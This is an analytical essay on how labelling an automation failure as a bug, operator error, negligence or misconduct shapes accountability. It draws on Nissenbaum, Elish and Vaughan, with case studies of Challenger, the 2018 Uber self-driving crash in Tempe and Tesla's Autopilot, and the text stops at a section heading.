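# Experiment, Operator Error or Misconduct: How the Label Given to an AI Failure Shapes Accountability

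## What the labels mean and what each one implies

The label of an AI failure is the name people give it, such as bug, glitch, operator error, negligence or misconduct. Companies, police forces, regulators and newspapers have argued over these labels after crashes of automated cars, wrongful deletions of online posts and military strikes that killed civilians. The choice of label bears on accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) defines using the work of the political scientist Mark Bovens. Under this definition, an actor is accountable when it owes an explanation of its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an oversight committee or a journalist, which can question the actor, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. Liability is a separate duty to compensate the victim, which the law sometimes imposes even on a party that did nothing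 wrong. Remediation is whatever people do after a failure, from fixing the software to punishing someone or withdrawing the product.

How far the name itself changes who answers and what gets repaired, and how far it merely records what happened, is hard to establish.

### One failure under four names

Suppose a hospital is trying out a program that recommends drug doses. The program reads a child's weight of 44 pounds as 44 kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose. A nurse who has approved several hundred of its recommendations without finding an error approves this one too, and the child suffers kidney damage.

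The vendor calls the failure a bug in a beta version, meaning a product released to users while it is still being tested. Under that label, the vendor's engineers are accountable, mostly to their own managers. They correct the unit conversion, and the program stays on the ward because the trial was meant to find such faults.

In its first statement, the hospital calls the failure operator error, meaning that the person who was driving, supervising or approving caused it. Under this label, the nurse must answer to a supervisor and perhaps to a licensing body. The hospital orders more training and leaves the program unchanged.

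A lawyer for the family alleges negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or organisation would have taken, whether or not anyone meant harm. A careful vendor would have tested the program with weights in pounds, and a careful hospital would have asked for proof of that test. Both must answer in court and may have to pay compensation and add safeguards. The program may return to use once it has passed that test.

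Then a former employee produces an email showing that two other hospitals had reported the same confusion of units, and that a manager at the vendor had left their reports out of the safety file. This is misconduct, and the manager and the company must answer to a regulator or a prosecutor. Correcting the code is no longer enough to justify keeping the program, because the hospital has lost its reason to believe what the vendor says about safety.

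The same failure can involve the bug, the nurse's oversight and the missing test. Calling it misconduct requires a further fact, in this case the email. Words such as "bug", "beta", "pilot" and "glitch" belong to an experimentation frame, which presents failure as an expected consequence of testing or learning. A misconduct frame presents the failure as a breach of duty that someone knew of, risked recklessly or concealed.

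Anyone who applies a label makes several claims, usually without stating them. One is about whether the harm was caused by the code, the nurse's approval or a decision made in an office months earlier. Investigators can trace causes a long way back, and where they stop largely determines what they identify as the cause.

The labels also differ in what they imply about foresight. Calling the failure a beta bug suggests that the vendor expected some errors but could not have predicted this one. Calling it negligence implies that the vendor should have checked for mixed-up units, because they are a familiar hazard. Calling it misconduct amounts to a claim that someone knew about the problem.

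The label also implies how much control someone had. "Operator error" implies that the nurse had the time, information and authority to reject the dose, which is less plausible if the screen showed the dose without the weight used to calculate it. Finally, the label affects the standard of conduct people apply. They tolerate frequent honest failure in a laboratory but not on a children's ward, and calling a system "beta" can lead them to extend some of the same tolerance to its use on the ward.

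| Label | Claim about the failure | Who must answer | Usual remedy | The system afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug, glitch, beta fault | A technical fault of the kind that testing exists to find; nobody could have predicted this instance | The developer, largely to itself | Software fix | Stays in use while testing continues |
| Operator error | The person at the controls could have prevented the harm and fell short of the instructions | The driver, pilot, nurse or analyst, to an employer, the police or a licensing body | Retraining, discipline, sometimes prosecution | Stays in use, often unchanged |
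| Negligence | A person or organisation should have foreseen the harm and did not take reasonable care | Usually the organisation, to a court or regulator | Compensation, new safeguards | Continues under conditions, or returns after a pause |
| Misconduct | Someone knew of the danger, took it recklessly or hid it | Managers and the organisation, to regulators or prosecutors | Penalties, dismissals | Suspension or withdrawal, at least until trust returns |

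These are tendencies, and the rows overlap. A driver can be negligent, for example, and a company can withdraw a product over a bug. Developers have a clear interest in the labels in the upper rows because, as the last column shows, a system with a bug or a careless operator can go on running. Victims, competitors and political opponents may have an equally clear interest in the lower ones.

### Bugs and the other barriers to accountability

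People suspected that "bug" could serve as an excuse before modern AI existed. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, which holds that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. Each barrier makes it harder to identify the cause, the fault or the person.

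The barrier of many hands arises because many people build a computer system, so the decision behind a failure may be far removed from the event that triggered it. Machine learning involves even more people, since one company may train a general model, another may adapt it, and a third may use it for a purpose neither of the others had in mind. Another barrier is the habit of blaming the computer. Nissenbaum likened this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet is part of the cause but has no intentions. She used "ownership without liability" to describe how software firms claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for them in the licence.

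Bugs are the barrier closest to the experimentation frame. Programmers speak of them as inevitable, "natural hazards of any substantial system" in Nissenbaum's phrase, which implies that nobody has to answer for them. But what counts as inevitable changes. When debugging tools improve, an error once seen as bad luck comes to be seen as sloppy work. Machine learning has also made some errors seem more acceptable, because a model that learns from data will always make some. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with an accuracy of 94 per cent. If it misjudges a patient, its developers can reply that they had predicted a 6 per cent error rate. If its accuracy falls well below 94 per cent in use, they can call that a bug, when the real reason may be negligence or a patient population unlike the training data. Developers who can give both replies can avoid answering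 for any result.

The reply about expected error may well be true, but somebody still decided that 94 per cent was good enough for release and can be asked why. The line between expected error and correctable fault can also move back. The paper points out that researchers could have treated discrimination by algorithms as a bug or as an intrinsic property of statistics, but they mostly traced it to biased data and began correcting for it.

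### The moral crumple zone

When nobody accepts responsibility for a failure, blame may fall on the human operator closest to it, even if the operator barely controlled the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology rather than the operator.

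The idea grew out of a study of autopilot litigation by Elish and her colleague Tim Hwang. They found that courts kept treating the pilot as responsible while automation took over more of the flying, as Elish wrote in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016). For decades, US regulations have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft.

Her main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without their readings the autopilot could not work, and the aircraft reverted to a mode in which the computer no longer prevented a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The angle between the wings and the airflow eventually reached 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer treated the reading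 as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

The French investigators listed the sensors, the design of the warnings, training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news outlets led with the pilots' role. A CNN report mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish traces part of the imbalance to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands over control with the specified notice, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. Yet pilots who mostly monitor a machine lose practice at flying. They also tend to become less attentive. This decline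 in attention among people who supervise a system that usually works is called automation complacency.

Elish writes that the crew of Flight 447 should have had the knowledge and time to recover, which makes the accident an imperfect example of someone without control. She studies public blame rather than legal liability, and relies largely on headlines and official reports about a few famous accidents. Her concept therefore describes a pattern, but these cases are too few to establish how common it is.

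Elish herself gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. Technicians had typed commands quickly and incorrectly, and the machine then indicated that it had delivered no dose when it had. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents were publicized nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is publicized soon after it happens and they could see that something was wrong.

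### Mistake or misconduct

The label given to a failure can change even after an official inquiry. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven, because rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket had failed. Engineers at the contractor had advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A presidential commission reported schedule pressure, broken rules and suppressed information. The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for an example of organisational misconduct and thought Challenger was one.

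In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how she came to reject that hypothesis. In the thirteenth month of her research, she compared the three most controversial apparent rule violations with NASA's procedures and found that managers had followed the rules in all three. Commission members had been angry, for instance, that a manager repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint, which they took to mean ignoring it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed record of an exception that engineers had reviewed. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake. Over several years, managers and engineers had found O-ring damage after flights, analysed it, judged it acceptable and treated each safe return as a precedent for accepting more. She called this the normalization of deviance.

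The appropriate remedy depends on the label. Punishing or replacing managers makes sense if they knowingly risked lives to meet a schedule, but if the organisation's budget, routines and structure produced the decision, their successors will face the same pressures and decide the same way. Vaughan predicted another accident, and in 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) criticises inquiries that stop at a technical flaw and some variant of operator error, because the organisation then fixes the part, retrains or replaces the person and believes the problem is solved. The Board's agreement with Vaughan is not quite independent support, since it had involved her in its work.

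Punishment may also deter less than expected when the charge of misconduct is correct. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) reviewed research on whether penalties deter organisations. In one set of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two contained evidence that anyone had carefully weighed costs against benefits. Some surveys of managers found a deterrent effect in some situations, so the evidence against punishment is suggestive at best.

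The kinder label has a drawback too. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had argued hardest against the Challenger launch, objected to Vaughan's draft: "You make us sound like puppets." A mistake with causes everywhere in an organisation comes close to Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, in which nobody in particular has to answer for the harm. The Columbia board tried to avoid this by insisting, in a passage that Spaceflight Now reproduced, that individuals remain responsible for their actions, while denying that resignations and transfers could solve NASA's problems.

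### Technology as a social experiment

NASA had also labelled the shuttle before any accident, calling it "operational" from 1982 although it was still in development. Richard Truly, who ran the space flight programme when flights resumed in 1988, said the word had fooled nobody inside NASA but was a signal to the public "that shouldn't have been sent". NASA then stopped describing the shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA still planned launches as if the shuttle could fly at or near any date it chose. Dropping the label therefore did little by itself to change the practice.

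In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) considers what the word "experimental" ought to change. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its risks and benefits on that basis. Introducing such a technology into society is a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. The boundary is blurry. People have operated nuclear power plants for decades, but they have hardly any experience of storing the waste for 10,000 years.

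Van de Poel derives sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment from codes of medical research. Several concern containing risk. Developers should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests. They should then contain the remaining risks as far as they reasonably can, expand the experiment gradually, monitor the results, and be able and willing to stop it. They should avoid irreversible harm, and compensate people if it happens anyway.

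Consent is harder to carry over from medicine. Nobody can find and ask everyone a new technology might affect, and if somebody could, any one of those people could veto benefits to everyone else. The information needed for consent may not exist either. Van de Poel instead asks that subjects be informed, that democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment, and that subjects be able to influence it and withdraw from it. Withdrawal is a demanding condition, since it is not obvious how a pedestrian would withdraw from a trial of cars on public streets. He presents the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and more as a basis for argument than as a checklist.

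On this view, a company that says in its defense "we were still testing" has admitted that it had certain duties. The vendor in the hospital example would have to say whether families knew about the trial, whether it began on one ward before spreading to others, and who had the power to stop it.

### Telling the label from the facts

None of this proves that labels have any effect of their own. People may call a failure misconduct because somebody hid evidence, and punish it for the same reason, in which case the label did not cause the punishment. To show that a label matters, one needs to compare cases with similar facts but different labels, or find a case whose label changed while the facts stayed the same.

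Real accidents rarely differ only in their labels, which makes a label's effect hard to isolate. The Therac-25 and Flight 447 received different labels, but their operators were also in different positions. Challenger's label did change, at least among scholars, but it changed because Vaughan learned things the commission had missed from an archive of more than 122,000 pages. Her book appeared ten years after the accident, too late to show what NASA would have repaired if the commission itself had said "mistake". Experimenters can isolate the effect by giving different people the same story under different labels, though in settings somewhat removed from real courts and companies.

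An early label can also influence which facts come to light. Fifteen working engineers were on the conference call on the eve of the Challenger launch, and the commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed launching. Vaughan attributes this to a three-month deadline and to hindsight, because investigators who already knew that the decision was a disaster looked for witnesses who could explain what was wrong with it. Their selection made the story of reckless managers and prudent engineers look better supported than it was.

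Timing can help in judging a label, because a label applied long before the evidence is available cannot simply summarize it. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the *Los Angeles Times* put human error in a front-page headline within two weeks, months before the presidential commission reported on the control room's design and the plant's management.

For any real failure, it matters who applied the label, when, and on what evidence. It matters just as much who lost money, liberty or reputation afterwards, what the developer or operator fixed, and what they deployed next.

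## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: the company was testing, the safety driver was convicted

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed, but she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television talent show. Prosecutors never charged Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

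### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published the fullest account of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators used the car's data to reconstruct the sequence of events. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 44 mph.

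| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Made the same two predictions in turn |
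| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

The software detected Herzberg early but never correctly predicted her path. To predict a path, it combined an object's recent positions with a typical goal for that class of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians to do so.

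The software determined that Herzberg was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. It then began a one-second delay, which Uber's engineers had programmed because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car sounded no alarm when it began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits, not to soften an impact. By then it could not prevent the collision, so it did not brake hard. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

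The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, and the simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the British firm Thatcham Research got broadly similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

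While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her last long glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She told the NTSB that she had been attending to the tablet used to log the software's errors, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Records from the streaming service showed that her account had been playing a programme throughout the trip.

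### From two operators to one

When Vasquez started training in 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other logged the software's mistakes on a laptop. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to the driver and replaced the laptop with the tablet. It told the NTSB that the tablet had made logging simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Former employees interviewed for Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) remembered managers urging them to "crush miles", and by late 2017 Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week. Some staff heard that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, but Uber says cost was not a factor in the decision. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, still used two people per car.

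The second person mattered because of automation complacency, which the NTSB noted gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Vasquez had driven the same loop more than 70 times. On the night of the crash, the car had prompted her to take over once, for a few seconds, in 39 minutes on public roads. A colleague in the next seat could have spotted Herzberg and made it awkward to look at a phone. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photographs on the job told Wired that they would not have done it with someone else in the car. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but one of them had also kept typing while the car was driving and did not remember it until managers showed him the video.

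Uber knew that operators were breaking the phone rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, retrained nine and fired nine. It could not have known how many others there were, because managers seldom checked the footage from the cameras facing the drivers, and Vasquez's supervisor did not report ever reviewing hers. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain about poorly trained drivers and frequent damage to the cars, and urged them to put the second operator back in the cars.

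### Who blamed whom

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or a computer was driving. She thought Uber was probably not at fault, though she would not rule out charges against Vasquez. Two days later Uber's representatives told police and federal investigators that the software had detected Herzberg but that avoiding her was Vasquez's job.

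In June, after obtaining the streaming records and testing visibility at the site, police called the crash "entirely avoidable" and calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg. They had first treated the crash as close to an unavoidable accident, and now they attributed it to operator error. They had good evidence for changing their minds about Vasquez, but they did not blame Uber in either account.

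The Maricopa County Attorney's Office would normally have decided on charges, but it had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign (Jones Day, 2019), so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. She gave no reasons in her letter, but she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen, because the crash video probably misrepresented the scene. Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County.

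The NTSB adopted its report eight months after her letter. It named the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard adequately against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

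In 2020 Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, punishable by up to eight years in prison. She pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers argued that Uber should share the responsibility because it had put her in the car alone and disabled the emergency braking (Evans, 2023, *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash*). In July 2023 she accepted a plea agreement, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to ABC15, the agreement would reduce her offence to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

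The two charges label Vasquez's conduct differently. Negligent homicide means causing a death through carelessness. Endangerment, in the wording quoted in newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023), means "recklessly" exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. She therefore admitted to a worse state of mind but not to causing Herzberg's death, and received a much lighter sentence than she had risked. The final label looks more like the result of a bargain than a considered judgment about what kind of failure it was.

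No court decided whether Uber had been negligent, either. The company settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and with her parents and son some months later. The NTSB's findings would have been of limited use in a lawsuit, since federal law bars its reports from evidence in civil actions for damages.

### How far Vasquez was to blame

The case against Vasquez is simple. Uber paid her to watch the road. Her training included spotting pedestrians who crossed outside crosswalks, and she knew the company banned phones. The show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so she did not turn to it after a long spell of boredom that night. On her first loop, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg.

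The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and from there the driver would have had a clear view of Herzberg under the streetlights. Braking fully within 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. That margin is small, but even late or partial braking would have made the impact less severe.

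In *Death By Uber 4*, the psychologist Marc Green defends Vasquez. He points out that the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, yet named it as the probable cause and treated the people who had put her in that position only as contributors. He suspects that investigators use "probable cause" for whatever happened last before a crash, usually something the operator did. He thinks it makes more sense to ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. Vasquez had a few seconds, while Uber had months and could draw on decades of research about people who monitor machines. Green applies the same test to Herzberg, who could have waited for the road to clear, and thinks her behaviour was probably the main cause of the crash.

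Green is right about the tension in the NTSB's findings, but he exaggerates when he writes that the board ignored the contributing factors in naming the cause, since it listed Uber's failures immediately afterwards. He also stretches the idea of complacency, which readily explains why an operator's eyes wander but less convincingly explains why one would start a television show before the drive. Still, more than 70 uneventful loops may well have made that feel safe. Green reports that Vasquez has since said she was using the messaging app Slack for work. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed that claim against the streaming records.

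Flavio Beltran, one of the operators fired for taking a photograph, rejected any comparison between his lapse and Vasquez's and told Wired that she had gone far beyond failing to do her job. His view should carry some weight, because he had done the same work alone. But the argument against Uber does not require Vasquez to be blameless. The company had already caught 18 operators using phones, though it rarely checked, so it had good reason to expect that some operator would be looking away when the software failed. It had still removed or disabled most of what might have prevented a death then. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. He saw automation complacency in Uber's managers as well as in Vasquez, because they had dropped the second operator when the tests seemed to be going well.

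Vasquez only partly fits what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because she could have taken control by touching the brake or the wheel. That is more control than the term usually implies, but to intervene in time she had to stay attentive through long, uneventful shifts.

### What "test vehicle" meant for Uber and for Vasquez

Calling the car a test vehicle gave Uber a reasonable explanation for the software's errors. The NTSB accepted that developers should expect a system under development to fail, and even that suppressing some braking might make technical sense. It concluded that the risk therefore depends on the safeguards around the system. Van de Poel similarly argues that people who experiment on the public must contain the risks and expand the experiment gradually. Uber had removed a safeguard as it added miles, and by Uber's own reasoning the unfinished software made the human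 operator more important.

In Arizona, having an operator in the car also exempted Uber from filing a safety statement. Uber had moved its cars there in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed Uber on Twitter within hours. His 2015 executive order did not require developers to apply before testing. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required companies testing empty cars to state in writing that the vehicles met certain safety conditions, but did not require this if someone was inside. Uber filed no statement because Vasquez or one of her colleagues was always in the car. The state thus treated the operator as a sufficient safeguard without asking how Uber trained or supervised its operators, or how many it put in each car.

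The experiment received little attention once Vasquez was charged. When a police officer at the scene asked whether she was the driver, she replied, "I'm the operator." Maricopa County Attorney Allister Adel announced the charge in a statement about distracted driving. The statement, quoted by KGUN 9, said people behind the wheel have a responsibility "to control and operate that vehicle safely". That description fits an ordinary motorist, but Vasquez's job was to supervise unfinished software that controlled the car and gave her almost no warning when it failed.

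It is hard to tell whether the label changed the outcome. A motorist in an ordinary car who killed someone while a show was streaming might well have faced the same charge, so the label isn't needed to explain Vasquez's prosecution. The word "test" may have made Uber's design choices look more excusable to Polk, but Nissenbaum's problem of many hands also makes it difficult to prove a crime against a company. Without Polk's reasons, we can't separate these two explanations. The label had a clearer effect before the crash, when a test with someone in the driver's seat required no safety filing.

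### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped road tests everywhere the next day. Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona a week later, and in May the company laid off its Tempe staff, including Vasquez. In December 2018 it resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

By then Uber had addressed nearly every weakness the NTSB described. It put two people in each car again, and a camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for jaywalking and braked without the one-second delay. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on because engineers had solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of Uber's sensors. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact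 and avoided Herzberg. The company also created a safety department independent of the development teams. These repairs suggest that the operator's carelessness was not the only cause of the crash.

SoftBank, Toyota and the parts maker Denso put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit in April 2019, a month after Polk cleared the company. The investment valued the unit at $7.25 billion. In December 2020, while Vasquez was awaiting trial, Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, a rival developer.

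Pennsylvania responded to the crash with testing guidance in July 2018. It asked developers how they would deal with inattentive operators and, for tests above 25 mph, called for either a second person in the front or extra training for a lone driver. Permits were voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied for one. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but did not change the state's rules. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, any other company could still test in Arizona as Uber had on the night Herzberg died.

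## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: a public beta with the driver held responsible

Uber hired people to watch over its unfinished software, whereas Tesla sells its driving software to the public and has customers supervise it in their own cars. For years the company told them that the software was unfinished and that they were responsible for whatever the car did. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami agreed that a driver using the software was mostly to blame for a young woman's death, but still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

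### From "beta" to "Supervised"

Tesla released Autopilot in 2015. It combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla labelled Autosteer a beta. In July 2016, shortly after the first American death in a car running Autopilot became public, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that this was not beta software in the normal sense, because Tesla tested every release before customers received it. He said the word was meant "to decrease complacency" among drivers, and that Tesla would drop it once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average American vehicle.

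Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more expensive product, also makes turns and drives on city streets. Tesla gave FSD Beta to a small group of customers in October 2020, then to drivers who scored well on Tesla's own rating of their driving, and in November 2022 to anyone in North America who had paid for it. The release notes warned that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". In 2024 Tesla dropped "Beta" and renamed the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

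The driver was still responsible after the name change. Tesla classes both products as Level 2 driver assistance on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 the driver remains fully responsible for driving while the system continuously helps with speed and steering, as NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) explains. Unlike "Beta", which described how finished the software was, "driver assistance" and "Supervised" describe the driver's duties.

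Together, the labels move much of the risk to the customer. If the software drives through a stop sign, Tesla can say that the owner should have expected mistakes from a beta and, as the responsible driver, should have caught this one. Tesla can treat the same event as operator error and as information for the next version. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Musk has acknowledged that customers supply the data Tesla uses to improve Autopilot. Uber paid and trained Rafaela Vasquez and could have checked the footage of her at work, whereas Tesla's customers pay the company and, as Tesla's own experts conceded, learn to use Autopilot mainly by trial and error.

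Releasing FSD Beta in stages met one of van de Poel's conditions for an acceptable experiment, that it should grow gradually. But only the car's owner saw the warnings, while pedestrians and other drivers shared the risk without accepting any terms.

Tesla defends this arrangement by arguing that an attentive driver with Autopilot has more help than a driver without it, and is no less responsible than anyone using ordinary cruise control. The company's advertising made that harder to believe. Tesla said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one car crashed during filming. In 2017 Musk predicted that in about two years owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars.

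The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. It noted that other manufacturers generally preferred words such as "assist". The court record contained less evidence that drivers were actually confused. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. Mary Cummings, an expert witness against Tesla, admitted that she had no study showing that the name or the beta message confused users. Experiments on system names address that question more directly.

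### Why Tesla objected to the word "recall"

In American vehicle law, a recall is the formal remedy for a safety defect. A manufacturer that learns of one must report it to NHTSA, notify owners and repair it for free. If Tesla can repair the defect with an over-the-air software update, the update counts as a recall, even though the owner doesn't have to take the car anywhere.

Musk wrote in February 2023 that the word "recall" was "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for an over-the-air update. He had a point, since most people hear the word and imagine a queue of faulty cars at a dealership. But calling an update a recall also has legal consequences. With an ordinary update, Tesla decides what to fix, what to tell customers and whether the fix has worked. A recall puts the defect on the public record and lets NHTSA question the remedy. In the terms Cooper and colleagues take from Bovens,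 it makes the company answerable to a forum.

Musk was responding to a recall of 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. NHTSA had found that the software could drive straight ahead from a turn-only lane or enter an intersection without fully stopping at a stop sign. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall and corrected the software. The problem was close to an ordinary bug, because the software drove badly and engineers could change how it drove.

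In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads, over how Autopilot supervised the driver. NHTSA had investigated crashes in which drivers braked or steered late or not at all. It found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that its strong control of the car and the ease of switching it on encouraged them to trust it. The agency therefore treated inattention, which Tesla called driver misuse, as partly a result of the design.

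Tesla again agreed to a recall without accepting NHTSA's analysis. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on Autosteer away from highways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. If Tesla had issued the update without a recall, the agency would have had no recall to review.

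### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home along Card Sound Road, a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he was pressing the accelerator and had raised the speed to 62 mph. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator, but Autosteer kept steering the car.

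McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car did not sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. The Tesla hit the Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

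McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later said that if he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car covered in about 11 seconds at that speed. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at stop signs was his job. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle and help him avoid collisions.

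Tesla already had evidence that McGee was not paying attention. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings. He often cleared a lockout by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had been locked out once and was one warning short of a second lockout. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system, whereas Uber had at least retrained or fired the operators it caught using phones.

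### Was the driver the only cause?

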